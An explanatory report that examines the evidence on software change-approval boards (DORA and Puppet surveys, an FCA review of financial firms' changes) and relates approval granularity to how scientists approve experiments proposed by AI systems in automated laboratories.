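# Change-approval boards in software delivery and what they show about approving AI-proposed experiments

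## What a change-approval board does and what approval granularity means

A change-approval board, which many organisations call a change advisory board (CAB), is a committee that decides whether a change to a running software system may go live. The change can be new code, a new setting or an alteration to a database. The board's members come from outside the team that made the change. The main alternative is peer review, in which another member of the author's team reads and approves the change, usually before the team merges it into the shared code.

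Surveys of software teams found that outside approval slowed releases and did not reduce failures. This finding is relevant to laboratories, which now have to decide how people should approve experiments that AI systems propose. A scientist could approve each experiment, a batch of experiments, or a whole campaign, which is a series of experiments toward one goal in which earlier results guide later choices. Approval granularity means how much activity one decision covers.

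### Where boards came from and what they are for

Change-approval boards come from ITIL, the Information Technology Infrastructure Library, which gives guidance on running IT services. *Introducing ITIL® (Version 5)*, a notice posted on a certification forum by Kitkatninja (2026), dates ITIL to the 1980s. CERN's *Glossary* of ITIL terms, from when a British government department owned ITIL, describes the board as a group that advises the change manager, who makes the decision, on assessing, prioritising and scheduling changes. Many boards have since begun making the decision themselves. For example, BYU's *Change Toolkit*, a guide for IT staff at Brigham Young University, describes the board there as the final decision-making body for medium- and high-risk changes.

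ITIL's fourth edition renamed change management "change enablement", which ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* presents as a shift from gatekeeping to helping changes through safely. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university guide to the practice, says ITIL 4 encourages organisations to let peer reviewers or automated tests authorise changes and to keep the board as a source of expert advice on high-impact ones. Under that guidance, an organisation can drop its weekly board and still follow ITIL.

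Boards exist partly to lower risk and partly to satisfy regulators. DORA, a research programme that has surveyed software teams since 2014, gives these as the two important goals of any approval process. Regulators usually require separation of duties (also called "segregation of duties"), which means that someone other than the author must approve a change, so that no individual controls the whole process. Boards also help teams coordinate. If two teams plan work on connected systems for the same night, a committee with members from every area is well placed to notice. DORA advises against using boards as gatekeepers but would keep them to notify and coordinate teams and to weigh business trade-offs such as speed to market against risk.

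Approval also shifts responsibility for the decision to the board, according to BYU's guide for its engineers. This protects the engineer, but it may also leave the person who knows the change best with less at stake. The guide presents the shift purely as support for the engineer.

### One change, two routes

Suppose a university engineer rewrites the part of the course-registration site that checks whether a student has passed the prerequisites, and finishes on a Thursday.

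In WashU IT's published procedure at Washington University in St. Louis, the next step is a request for change. The form covers the system, the risk, the date, the outage window, the number of customers affected, the steps, the test plan and the back-out plan, but not the code itself. The back-out plan sets out how to undo the change, and a good one also specifies when to do so. In BYU's example, engineers will reverse a database upgrade if error rates pass 5% within ten minutes.

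The board meets on Wednesdays from 10 a.m. to noon, with representatives of each functional area of the IT department. The engineer or a delegate must attend to discuss the change. Approval must be unanimous, so one member's rejection sends the request back to its author, although an executive director or the chief information officer can overrule the board. After the meeting, a communications team notifies the affected customers, who must have at least a week's notice. The code that the engineer finished on Thursday therefore reaches students thirteen days later, on a Wednesday, at the earliest. After testing the released change, the engineer closes the request as successful or rolled back.

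More frequent meetings would only partly shorten the wait for a change. The hospital board described in Stanford University's *Change Lead Times* meets every Tuesday and Thursday, but a change still needs five business days' notice relative to the board's approval, or ten if it will affect users.

Under the process that DORA recommends, the engineer splits the same rewrite into small pieces and submits each as a pull request, which is a proposed code change. A teammate reads the new lines, comments and approves. The development platform records who approved what, and that record meets the requirement for separation of duties. Automated tests run on each piece, and if one fails, the piece goes back to the engineer within minutes or hours, while they still remember the work.

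O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps*, a guide for teams that both build and run their software, describes a gradual "canary" release, in which the new version goes first to a single server. Monitoring software looks for errors or bad trends in key figures. If it finds any, it restores the old version and closes the release pipeline until a fix is ready. If the new version runs without problems for a set period, it goes to more servers and finally to all of them. The team can also ship the new prerequisite check switched off, behind a "feature flag", and turn it on for a few students at a time. The whole process can take less than a day, and the guide discusses developers who release changes 10 or 50 times daily.

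Peer review and board approval both require someone other than the author to review a change before it reaches the live system. A teammate sees the code and knows what surrounds it, while the board sees a form and knows the calendar and the neighbouring systems. DORA criticises the use of boards to catch errors because people so far from a change may not understand its implications. Some organisations use both kinds of review. Reed College's *Change Advisory Board (CAB) Standard* requires a technical peer or supervisor to confirm that the change is sound and its rollback plan is viable before the board considers it.

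### How software teams count failures

The claims about boards rest on four measures of software delivery, which Harvey, in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, defines roughly as follows.

- Deployment frequency: how often a team releases changes to the live system.
- Lead time: how long a change takes from the moment its author commits the finished code to the moment it runs in production.
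- Change fail rate: the share of releases that need immediate intervention afterwards.
- Restore time: how long the team takes to recover from such a failure.

Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, describes how the definitions have changed. Restore time once covered outages of any origin, including data-centre failures, but in 2023 DORA narrowed it to failures caused by a release. In 2024 DORA added a fifth measure, the share of releases that are unplanned repairs. Change fail rate matters most for judging whether boards make anything safer. In the first study, in 2014, it did not correlate well enough with the other three measures to form a single scale with them, and the researchers left it out of that year's definition of performance.

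A "failure" in these figures is something that people repair, typically with a rollback, which returns the system to its previous version, or a hotfix, a small urgent correction. Restore time assumes there is a working state to return to. The measures also ignore severity when counting failures, so five minutes of a garbled page and a full day without course registration each count as one failed release. This is a reasonable simplification for most software, but the measures don't account for losses that nobody can reverse, such as a used-up sample or an injury.

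The change fail rate also depends on how many changes a team puts into each release, even when the changes are equally good. Suppose a team makes 100 changes, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a failure. If the team releases them one at a time, the change fail rate is about 2%. If it releases them in five batches of 20, each batch fails with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The expected number of failed releases falls slightly, from 2 to about 1.7, but the team now has to look for the cause of each failure among 20 changes instead of one, and rolling back a release to undo one faulty change also removes the other 19.

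### Four choices inside one approval

The two routes differ in several ways at once, so it is easy to attribute the effect of one difference to another. Any approval process involves at least four choices.

| Choice | Weekly board | Peer review with automated tests |
|---|---|---|
| How much one approval covers | One request, which can bundle many alterations | One pull request, ideally small |
| Who gives it | Representatives of other teams | A teammate of the author |
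| When | After the work is complete, often a week or more before release | Before the team merges the code |
| Which changes need it | Those above some level of risk | Every change |

In practice, these choices vary separately. BYU sends medium- and high-risk changes to its board, while low-risk changes need only a service manager's approval and two business days' notice. This distinction affects only which changes the board sees. WashU changes the timing of approval in emergencies. A representative of each area is asked to approve an emergency change within 24 hours, but engineers can act before they get that approval.

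The amount that one approval covers can also vary. Boards have long used what ITIL calls a standard change, a low-risk and fairly common task that follows a written procedure. At WashU, deploying new computers for a department is a standard change. The board does not review each instance. Under Virginia Tech's rules for routine changes, the owner of a system approves a procedure, and that approval authorizes designated people to make an open-ended series of changes by following it.

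The best-known finding concerns the second row of the table and the formality of the process. DORA found that approval by an outside board or senior manager was associated with worse delivery performance, and found no evidence that a more formal external review was associated with lower change fail rates. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) also looked at formality, and linked what it called "orthodox" approval to inefficient change management. Neither result establishes how many changes a single decision should cover.

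The survey evidence bears on approval granularity only indirectly. Board review requires a form, a meeting and a wait, whether the change is ten lines or ten thousand, so teams have a reason to submit changes in batches. DORA argues that slow approval therefore leads to larger and rarer releases, which have a greater impact on the live system and fail more often, and reports that its data supported the argument. This is evidence about how much goes live at once, which is different from how much a person approves at once. Under a standard-change procedure, one approval covers many small changes, and the people making them can stop after the first one that goes wrong. When a board approves a quarterly release in a single vote, both the approval and the release are large. The survey results are evidence against the quarterly release, but they are much less relevant to the standard-change procedure.

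### The same choices in an AI-guided laboratory

In an AI-guided laboratory, an AI system proposes an experiment, a person approves it, robots or instruments carry it out, and the results return to the AI, which proposes the next one. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term "self-driving laboratory" for systems that select, run and analyse physical experiments in a closed loop within a defined domain, and traces the design to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery. The person's part in the loop varies. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) says that execution is usually automated, while a human still judges whether a proposed design is feasible, useful and informative. In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and software rejected designs that the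 robots could not physically carry out. The robots prepared and measured the remaining mixtures, and the data went back to the model for the next of six rounds. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that people were still needed to handle reagents and improve the protocol.

That project also shows that the word "experiment" can mean different things. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues call a whole plate an experiment. Each plate was a plastic tray of 384 small wells that held 78 different mixtures in four copies each, plus controls. They count 480 plates and 29,527 distinct mixtures over six months. A rule that a person must approve every experiment could therefore have meant 480 decisions for plates or 29,527 for mixtures. Approving each round would have taken six decisions, and approving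 the whole campaign would have taken one.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses all three approval units. It is built around an instrument that separates a chemical mixture and identifies its components by mass. For a single experiment, the AI agent fills in a form for one injection, which is one measurement of one sample, and a researcher submits it. The agent may submit the form itself only if the researcher has switched on its permission to act. For a plate, the agent drafts a layout on a 96-well grid, showing which chemicals go where and in what amounts. The researcher corrects and confirms the layout, which registers every filled well at once. Only registered wells can go to the instrument. For a campaign, the researcher clicks once to approve a card listing the wells the agent may measure, the objective, the maximum number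 of injections and the measurement method. The agent then picks each measurement without asking, and software checks every request against the approved limits.

In this system, a larger unit also brings a different form and different checks, so comparing its three modes would mix the effects of several of the four choices. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes a laboratory agent that comes closer to isolating granularity. The agent can submit a single task, a full protocol or an entire optimisation campaign, and it needs the user's explicit approval before any operation that changes something. The same scientist gives that approval at the same point in the process, whether it starts one task or a campaign of many runs.

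## The surveys that found boards slow and no safer

Most of the evidence against change-approval boards comes from the State of DevOps reports, a series of surveys of people who work in software and IT. In DevOps, the people who write software and the people who run it share responsibility for both, and they usually release small changes often. The surveys provide good evidence that boards slow releases, but much weaker evidence that boards do nothing to prevent failures. The two findings usually appear together, as if they were equally well supported.

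### What the researchers asked and found

In December 2013 Puppet Labs, which made software for automating IT systems, ran a survey with the publisher IT Revolution Press and the consultancy ThoughtWorks. More than 9,200 people in 110 countries answered. About a third worked in technology or web software, and 83% were practitioners such as developers and system administrators. The results appeared in the *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014).

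The researchers combined deployment frequency, lead time and restore time into a single score for "IT performance", then looked for practices that predicted it. How an organisation approved its changes was among the five strongest predictors. Performance was lower where an outside body had to approve a release, and higher where the technical team relied on peer review. Looking at each measure separately, the researchers found that external approval had a large negative effect on throughput (the speed and frequency of releases), a negligible effect on failed changes and no effect on restore time. They gave no figures for these effects. Jez Humble, one of the researchers, wrote on his Continuous Delivery blog in *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is Here!* (2014) that boards greatly reduced throughput and did almost nothing for stability.

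The finding about speed would be believable without any survey, since lead time includes every day that finished code waits for a meeting.

Humble, Nicole Forsgren and Gene Kim, who had all worked on the 2014 report, published the book *Accelerate* in 2018. It covers four years of research, according to Warne's *Book review* (2019). They compared four rules for approving changes. Yong's reading notes, also titled *Accelerate* (2021), list the rules and the results.

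| Rule for approving changes | Delivery performance |
|---|---|
| External approval for every change | Lower |
| External approval for high-risk changes only | No correlation |
| Peer review only | Higher |
| No approval process | Higher |

The second row matters more than the first for deciding how much one approval should cover. Outside approval was associated with worse performance when it applied to every change, but the authors found no relationship when it applied only to high-risk changes. This is some evidence that an organisation can keep outside approval for its riskiest changes without the usual loss of speed.

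The last row is a reason to be cautious about what "performance" means here. Teams with no approval process were among the better performers, alongside teams that used peer review. If this were a result about safety, it would suggest that nobody needs to check changes, whether through boards or peer review. The authors instead recommended a lightweight process, such as peer review, that can still reject bad changes. According to Yong's notes, high performers still handled 48% of change approvals manually, against 59% for low performers.

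The explanation is probably how the surveys scored performance. In passages that goncalossilva copied from the book, the authors explain that only lead time, release frequency and restore time held together statistically as one measure, as in 2014. They counted restore time as a measure of stability. DORA, which grew out of these surveys, now groups the measures differently. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) lists recovery time under throughput, and the change fail rate and the share of releases that are unplanned repairs under instability. Under that grouping, the scores used in 2014 and in the book measured only throughput. A finding that boards lowered "performance" therefore meant that they made delivery slower, and the evidence on failures is in the separate results for the change fail rate.

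*Accelerate* also found that teams free to experiment without asking permission tended to belong to organisations with better profitability, productivity and market share. Those experiments were in product development and tied to customer feedback, and the outcomes were commercial, so the result offers little guidance on experiments that could injure someone or use up a scarce sample.

The next large test was DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, which surveyed almost 1,000 people and included two new sets of questions. One measured how far an organisation had a "heavyweight" process, in which a board or senior manager outside the team must approve significant changes. The other measured whether people had a clear process, meaning that they knew every step from "submitted" to "accepted" and were confident of getting approval in good time.

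The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by deployment frequency, lead time, time to restore service and change fail rate. The typical "elite" performer released several times a day and restored service within an hour. The typical low performer released once every one to six months and took between a week and a month to restore service. Respondents with a heavyweight process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, while those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite.

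The figure of 2.6 is easier to interpret alongside the size of the low-performing group, which was 12% of the sample. If half of all respondents had a heavyweight process, about 17% of that half would have been low performers, compared with about 7% of the other half. That would be a considerable difference, but more than four-fifths of the people with heavyweight approval would still have been in a better-performing group. The statistical link between change approval and delivery performance was also among the weaker ones in DORA's model. It reached only the 0.05 significance level, while most of the links reached the stricter 0.001 level.

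The result for clear processes has a different weakness. People who are confident of getting changes approved in good time probably work somewhere with short lead times, which are part of what makes a performer elite, so some of the association comes from asking about nearly the same thing twice. The result still suggests that a board is less of a burden when people understand its rules, and DORA advises organisations that cannot yet drop formal approval to explain it better.

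The 2019 result is hard to reconcile with the second row of the table. DORA's heavyweight process required outside approval for "significant" changes, which sounds closer to the book's rule for high-risk changes than to its rule for all changes. The book reports no relationship between outside approval of high-risk changes and performance, whereas DORA found a clearly negative one for significant changes. Perhaps many organisations treat most of their changes as significant. The respondents may also have had different processes in mind, or the book's null result may have been due to chance. The two publications don't establish whether requiring outside approval only for some changes harms performance.

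### Why the surveys could have missed a safety benefit

The 2014 researchers could hardly have detected a reduction in failures from boards, because none of the practices they tested correlated with the change fail rate. Those practices included automated testing and version control, which keeps a record of every change so that a team can return to an earlier state. The researchers also left the change fail rate out of their performance score.

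It seems more likely that the answers about failures were too noisy to show the effects of these practices than that none of the practices affects failures. Few engineers would accept that automated testing makes no difference to how often releases break, and if the survey could not detect the benefit of testing, it could not have detected a similar benefit from boards. The answers did contain some information, since high-performing organisations had change fail rates 50% lower than the rest. But the researchers would probably have found a "negligible effect on failed changes" whether or not boards worked.

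The result in *Accelerate* deserves more weight. By then the authors had found that continuous delivery, the practice of keeping software ready for release at all times, predicted a lower change fail rate. Their measure could therefore pick up a link with at least one practice, yet it showed no correlation with external approval. It is unclear how much benefit this rules out, because a correlation near zero could come from a precise estimate or a very uncertain one, and the quoted finding doesn't include a range of uncertainty.

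In its 2019 survey, DORA asked what percentage of changes led to degraded service and needed a fix, and offered six bands as answers, the lowest from 0% to 15%. If a board halved a team's failures, from 12% of changes to 6%, the team would tick the same box before and after. The typical elite, high and medium performer all chose that lowest band, so the survey could not show most of the differences among reasonably careful teams. DORA reported that elite performers had a change fail rate seven times lower than low performers, which matches the ratio between the midpoints of two bands, 53% and 7.5%.

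Boards might also prevent clashes between teams working on connected systems. These clashes may be rare and expensive, so stopping one a year could save an organisation a great deal of money but barely lower its change fail rate, which ignores severity.

There is another reason to doubt that boards are harmless. The typical low performer in 2019 reported that between 46% and 60% of changes failed. If people with heavyweight approval were more likely to be low performers, they probably reported more failures too. DORA's summary claimed that heavyweight approval harms stability as well as speed. In the detailed discussion, the researchers said only that they had found no evidence of lower change fail rates and some support for their theory that extra approvals lead to larger, riskier releases.

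### Conflicting statements about failures and recovery

The publications also contradict one another in places. In 2019 DORA wrote that earlier research had found heavyweight approval to be "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Read literally, this means that organisations with more formal approval had fewer failures, the benefit boards are supposed to provide. In the next paragraph the researchers reported no evidence of this benefit and called that result consistent with earlier research. Both statements cite the 2014 report.

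The authors probably use "negatively correlated" to mean "associated with worse results". The best-known passage of *Accelerate*, which appears in Goodreads' *Accelerate Quotes*, says that external approvals were negatively correlated with lead time, deployment frequency and restore time. Taken literally, a negative correlation with lead time would mean that delivery was faster with boards, yet *Accelerate* goes on to explain that external approval slows things down. If the 2019 sentence uses the phrase in the same way, it means that boards were associated with more failures. The 2014 researchers did not find that either, as they reported a negligible effect.

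The sources also disagree about restore time. Puppet Labs reported in 2014 that external approval had no impact on it, but *Accelerate* reported a negative relationship. Data from the later surveys could explain the difference. Boards could plausibly slow recovery, since a team without an emergency procedure must wait for approval before releasing a repair. But the claim that they do rests on *Accelerate*, not on the 2014 survey.

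The passage ends with the verdict that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". This has long been used as an argument against boards, including in regulated industries. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, for example, quotes it as a conclusion about how ineffective boards are. The verdict fairly summarizes the results on speed, but as a statement about safety it rests on a correlation of about zero with a measure that the authors had found difficult to use.

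### Puppet's four kinds of firm

DORA later moved to Google, and Puppet continued with surveys of its own. For their 2020 report, Puppet and CircleCI surveyed more than 2,400 people and asked about approval in more detail than earlier surveys had. They called approval "orthodox" when a committee approves changes, several levels of management must sign off, changes can happen only at set times, and the person who requests a change may not carry it out. They called it "adaptive" when the team approves its own changes, reviews them afterwards, or gets approval in advance by showing that it can make a change safely.

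Firms with more orthodox approval were more likely to have a highly inefficient process for managing changes. The share was 9% among firms with little orthodox approval, 58% among those with a medium amount and 83% among those with a lot.

This result is partly circular. Puppet and CircleCI counted a process as efficient if changes needed only one approval, the mandatory wait was under two weeks, documentation took little time, the approver had the right skills, and changes worked without having to be backed out. A firm that requires a committee and several managers to agree fails the first criterion however well its changes turn out. Fixed release times also make long waits more likely. Only the last of the five criteria concerns whether the changes worked. The jump from 9% to 83% therefore mainly reflects how efficiency was defined, and it doesn't show how much of the extra work was wasted.

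The researchers also sorted firms into four clusters by how much they relied on orthodox approval and on automation. They rated the effectiveness of each firm's process by combining efficiency, "implementation success" and "performance sentiment". Implementation success covered the change fail rate and how often the firm released. Performance sentiment covered what employees thought of the process, including whether it reduced risk and downtime.

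| Cluster | Orthodox approval | Automation | High effectiveness | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering-driven | Low | High | 32% | 60% | 8% |
| Ad hoc | Low | Low | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Governance-focused | High | Low | 11% | 59% | 31% |
| Operationally mature | High | High | 3% | 38% | 58% |

Automation did not make up for slow approval in these data. Firms with heavy approval and heavy automation had the worst results, behind firms that relied on committees and had little automation. Ad hoc firms, which had little formal approval or automation, came second. Puppet and CircleCI attribute this ranking to the ad hoc firms' lack of process, which kept inefficiency low, and to their fairly good implementation success. The circularity affects this table too, since efficiency is one of the three ingredients of effectiveness, but both clusters with heavy approval also scored poorly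 on implementation. That measure mixes release frequency with failures, so a firm could score badly just by releasing rarely.

Employees of the "operationally mature" firms, which had a lot of both approval and automation, had the highest opinion of their own process of any group in the survey. Yet 93% of these firms had low or very low efficiency, and as a group they had lower rates of successful changes and longer lead times. Puppet and CircleCI suggest that people who have put great effort into a process, and have the documents to show for it, tend to believe that it has improved things. If so, approvers' confidence is poor evidence that approval works.

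Respondents at these firms also said that colleagues often approved changes without proper consideration and that teams regularly bypassed the process without consequences. But boards that nobody took seriously don't fully explain the survey's poor results, because employees at the governance-focused firms mostly followed the rules and implementation success there was very low too.

Employees at engineering-driven firms made the opposite mistake, underrating their process even though they had the best implementation results. Puppet and CircleCI explain this with the example of a firm that makes 500 changes a week, of which 1% fail. Despite the low failure rate, its staff see about one incident every working day. For software, this mostly affects morale. But where each failure does lasting damage, the number of failures matters as much as the rate, and a process that allows far more changes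 may do more total harm even if each change is safer.

The clusters also differed in company size and industry. In the governance-focused cluster, 40% of people worked for companies with more than 5,000 employees, and finance and healthcare were strongly represented. The engineering-driven cluster was mainly small technology companies. A large bank with decades-old systems would probably release more slowly than a small web company even if both used the same approval process.

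### Whether boards cause the poor performance

All of these surveys compare different organisations at one point in time, so it is difficult to tell whether boards cause poor performance, result from it, or merely accompany it. Hearn (2022), in *Accelerate and Farmers’ Gates*, illustrates the problem with a saying from the farming community where he grew up, that a good farmer has good gates. A researcher could probably predict which farmers were good from the state of their gates, but that wouldn't mean a bad farmer could improve by repairing them. Hearn suspects that some of the practices in *Accelerate* improve performance and that others, like good gates, only accompany it.

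The most serious problem with the survey evidence on boards is that failures may lead organisations to set them up. DORA itself observed in 2019 that organisations often respond to trouble with releases by adding more approvals. Suppose 40% of a company's changes fail, so it sets up a board, and the rate falls to 30%. A competitor that never had much trouble has no board and a rate of 10%. In a survey that year, the company with the board would have three times its competitor's failure rate, even though the board had prevented a quarter of its failures. DORA warned that adding approvals would make things worse, but a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether approvals cause failures or failures lead to approvals. Selection could also make boards look better than they are, for instance if unusually careful organisations both set up boards and test their software thoroughly.

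An organisation's size and the design of its software could mislead in a similar way. DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and suggested heavyweight processes and tightly coupled systems as among the reasons. In a tightly coupled system, engineers cannot safely change one part without attending to the others. This makes releases slow and failures far-reaching, and gives managers good reason to want a committee to coordinate the work. The coupling could therefore cause both the board and the poor performance.

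Critics have also questioned whether the survey answers are reliable. An essay on the technology site HackerNoon gives the example of asking people whether their colleagues eat a lot of greens and whether they exercise a lot. People who like their workplace would probably say yes to both, so the answers would correlate even if diet and exercise were unrelated. Similarly, an engineer who resents the board may also give a pessimistic estimate of how often changes fail. Organisations can distort the numbers too. One reader of Warne's review described a workplace where management introduced a "first time right" target. After that, people approved every change in a way that prevented it from counting as a failure, and the official change fail rate was zero.

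One of the essay's weaker arguments is that all of DORA's outcome measures are about speed, which is not true of the change fail rate. But it has a point about openness. DORA does not publish its raw data, whereas members of the British Polling Council must release full tables, with the questions, within two working days of publishing a poll. Another reader of Warne's review complained that not all of the survey questions behind *Accelerate* were public. Without the data, nobody outside the team can check how uncertain the null result on failures is, or whether it holds among large companies alone. The essay also notes that Puppet and Google Cloud, which paid for the research, both benefit when developers release more often.

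Puppet Labs conceded that its 2014 survey did not use a truly random sample, and relied on the sample's size and variety instead. In 2019 DORA recruited people through email lists, social media and its sponsors' contacts, and asked them to pass the survey on. The researchers accepted that this probably limited the sample to organisations that already knew about DevOps. Such a sample would largely miss organisations where boards work well and nobody has heard of DevOps. The researchers nevertheless quoted a margin of error of 3%, which is valid only for a random sample.

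Forsgren defended the approach in her talk *What We Learned from Four Years of Sciencing the Crap Out of DevOps*. She said researchers may go beyond reporting correlations if they follow the same subjects over time, run a randomised experiment, or start from a theory and test its predictions. The surveys did only the last of these, and where a question had no theory behind it, the team reported only a correlation. Forsgren also described checks on the quality of the answers, such as pilot tests, comparisons of early and late responders, and tests for the distortion that arises when one person answers every question. In 2019, DORA added the practical argument that companies will not sacrifice profits to serve as a control group.

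Researchers who start from a theory and commit to a prediction are less likely to be misled by chance patterns than those who search a large set of answers for any pattern. But this does not help when two theories predict the same pattern. Organisations with boards would perform worse if boards caused trouble, but also if trouble led organisations to set up boards. Warne, who liked the book and used many of its practices, finished the chapters on method unsure whether the analysis established causes or only correlations. *A review of Accelerate* called the main recommendations mostly fine but judged the methods too weak to support the claim of scientific validation. That seems about right for boards, since the advice to prefer peer review may well be good and the surveys are only part of the reason to follow it.

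There was also a dispute about whether to use surveys at all. Forsgren and Mik Kersten argued in a paper, summarised in DX's *Measuring via Surveys Versus Systems*, that surveys have advantages over data taken directly from software tools. Some things, such as whether a team welcomes new ideas, can only be learned by asking people, and a version control system has no record of files that people never put into it. The argument is much weaker for failed changes, because many organisations log their releases and rollbacks, and a count from those logs would be better evidence than an employee's choice among six bands.

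### Earlier studies that credited change control

Before he worked on the State of DevOps reports, Gene Kim spent years on research that seems to support the opposite view. He was then chief technology officer of Tripwire, which sells software for detecting changes to computer systems, and he worked with the IT Process Institute, a research organisation. In his talk *Prioritizing Processes and Controls for Effective and Measurable Security*, Kim (2006) credited the best IT organisations with a "culture of change management" and a constant desire to detect deviations before they caused a catastrophe. Six months later, in *A Checklist for Process Improvement*, Kim (2007) wrote that these organisations had built controls into almost every part of their daily work.

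The IT Process Institute's early benchmark survey covered 98 organisations, according to Tenable's *Security and IT Controls*. The researchers sorted the organisations into high, medium and low performers, using measures such as the share of changes that succeeded, the amount of unplanned work and the number of servers each administrator could manage. They also interviewed each organisation about its controls. They tested 63 controls from COBIT, a framework that auditors use, and identified 21 "foundational" ones that they said improved performance, according to the institute's *Research Studies*. The institute's later *IT Controls Performance Benchmark* used data on more than 330 organisations to narrow the list further, and reported that 12 of 53 controls predicted 60% of the variation in performance. Its *Change Configuration and Release Performance Study* compared 57 recommended practices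 with 15 measures of performance at 341 organisations, and found seven factors that best predicted top results.

These studies share the main weakness of the later surveys, since they too compared organisations and inferred why some performed better. The 60% figure may also overstate how well the controls predict performance. If researchers pick the best 12 of 53 predictors and then test them on the same organisations, part of the fit will be due to chance. Tripwire also had a commercial interest, because its business depended on companies wanting strict control of changes, much as Puppet's depended on companies wanting to automate them.

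Still, the two bodies of research conflict less than they appear to. A "culture of change management" is much broader than a committee vote. It can mean that few people have permission to alter a live system, that every alteration leaves a record, and that someone notices quickly when a system differs from its approved state. A team that uses peer review, version control and automated monitoring does all of this. In 2014 Kim and his colleagues listed peer review, version control and proactive monitoring among the five best predictors of performance. The two bodies of research differ mainly on who should approve a change and when.

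*The New Change Management*, a post by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, reports that effective change management correlated strongly with availability, the share of time that a system is working. This was one of the strongest relationships in the firm's research on technology operations. But a significant percentage of organisations still sent every change to a board, whatever the risk, and this practice had no correlation with availability, business results or the change fail rate. The post does not explain how Forrester judged change management to be "effective". If respondents judged their own change management, those whose systems rarely went down would naturally have rated it generously.

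The Forrester analyst also objects to citing *Accelerate* as proof that organisations can do without a change process. In the analyst's view, the book is about whether approval is central or local, and any organisation that tracks failed changes already has some kind of change process. Forrester's result on boards, like the first row of the book's table, applies to organisations that treat every change alike. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* now warns against doing so, because a uniform process leaves people unable to concentrate on the changes that need real attention. It advises teams to identify high-risk changes early and examine them more closely.

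## A regulator's count of a million changes at British financial firms

In February 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published *Implementing Technology Change*, a review of how these firms change their IT systems. The FCA analysed firms' records of more than a million changes to live systems in 2019. It could therefore count failures, whereas the State of DevOps researchers had to rely on employees' estimates. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the FCA also used two questionnaires, one of them confidential, and held industry workshops.

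### How often changes failed

The main failure rates appear in Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, from a legal news service.

| Type of change | Share that caused an incident | Number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 1.6% | 13,767 |
| Major changes | 3.8% | About 2,600 |
| Emergency changes | 1.5% | Not given |

Moyle, Traill and Tyndall (2021), in *Implementing technology change successes and pitfalls in financial services*, define major changes as those with high risk or high impact. If 2,600 incidents amount to 3.8% of major changes, the firms made about 68,000 major changes, or about 8% of all changes. These caused 19% of the incidents, so even a perfect board that reviewed only major changes would not have prevented the other four-fifths or so.

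The totals don't quite match. The 13,767 incidents are 1.6% of about 860,000 changes, but the regulator counted more than a million, so the failure rate may come from a subset of the records. FinTech Futures' *More than 90% of UK's financial firms still rely on legacy tech* gives an average of around 35,000 changes per firm, which would mean about 25 firms. Out-Law's figure of around 80 customer-facing incidents per firm gives nearly the same number of firms, because 14% of all the incidents affected customers.

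The FCA also looked at severity, which the surveys' change fail rate does not measure. Changes were the root cause of 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents in 2019, but of 24% of those that firms classified as high severity, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). Customer-facing incidents caused by changes thus tended to do more damage than other incidents. In announcing the review, the FCA called failed changes one of the main causes of disruption at these firms.

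Firms' records still depend on someone connecting an incident to the change that caused it. *Learning from Change* (2026) covers 175,000 change tickets from one company in a regulated environment. The researchers counted a change as harmful if an incident ticket named it in a "Caused by Change" field or blamed it in the description of the solution. They found that about 2.4% of changes had caused an incident, even though they included only the top two of five priority levels. A harmful change counted as a success if staff never identified it as the cause or never wrote it down. The FCA's 1.6% is probably too low for the same reason.

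Emergency changes often go ahead without the usual checks, yet they failed slightly less often than average. The difference was only 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to be much evidence against boards. The FCA was unsure of the cause, but suggested that staff may be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that an incident may already be open when they make the change. If an incident is already open, staff may well treat a failed repair as part of it instead of recording a new one, so the low rate could partly reflect unrecorded failures.

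### What a 93% approval rate can show

Change-approval boards (CABs) approved 93% of the major changes they reviewed in 2019, FinTech Futures reports, and some boards rejected nothing all year. The FCA wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism". The law firm Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) describes a tendency towards "rubber-stamping". It adds that most respondents were confident in their ability to assess risks and approve major changes, but probably rated their own work too highly.

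The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a board is useful. Suppose three boards each receive 1,000 major changes and reject 70. Of the 930 that go live, about 35 fail, which matches the FCA's rate of 3.8%.

The first board rejects changes at random. Of its 1,000 proposals, 38 would fail, and it stops about three of those along with 67 sound ones. The second board rejects only changes that would have failed, and prevents two-thirds of the 105 failures that would have occurred without it. The third board also rejects at random, but engineers know they will have to answer questions, so they test more thoroughly and write better back-out plans. Without the board, 105 of their changes would have failed. The extra preparation reduces the number of faulty proposals to 38, and the board approves about 35 of those.

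| Board | Failures without the board | Approval rate | Failures with the board | Failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects at random | 38 | 93% | 35 | 3 |
| Rejects only bad changes | 105 | 93% | 35 | 70 |
| Makes teams prepare better | 105 | 93% | 35 | 70 |

A regulator who saw only the approval and failure rates could not tell these three boards apart, even though the first is nearly useless and the other two are very valuable.

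An approval rate limits what rejection can achieve. A board that rejects 7% of proposals can prevent at most 70 failures per thousand proposals by doing so, which would still be a large benefit when only 35 remain. If a board rejects nothing, any benefit must come from better preparation, revisions during the review or moving changes to a safer time. The boards that went a year without a rejection are therefore more worrying than the average approval rate of 93%. The effect on preparation may also fade once engineers learn that the board never rejects anything.

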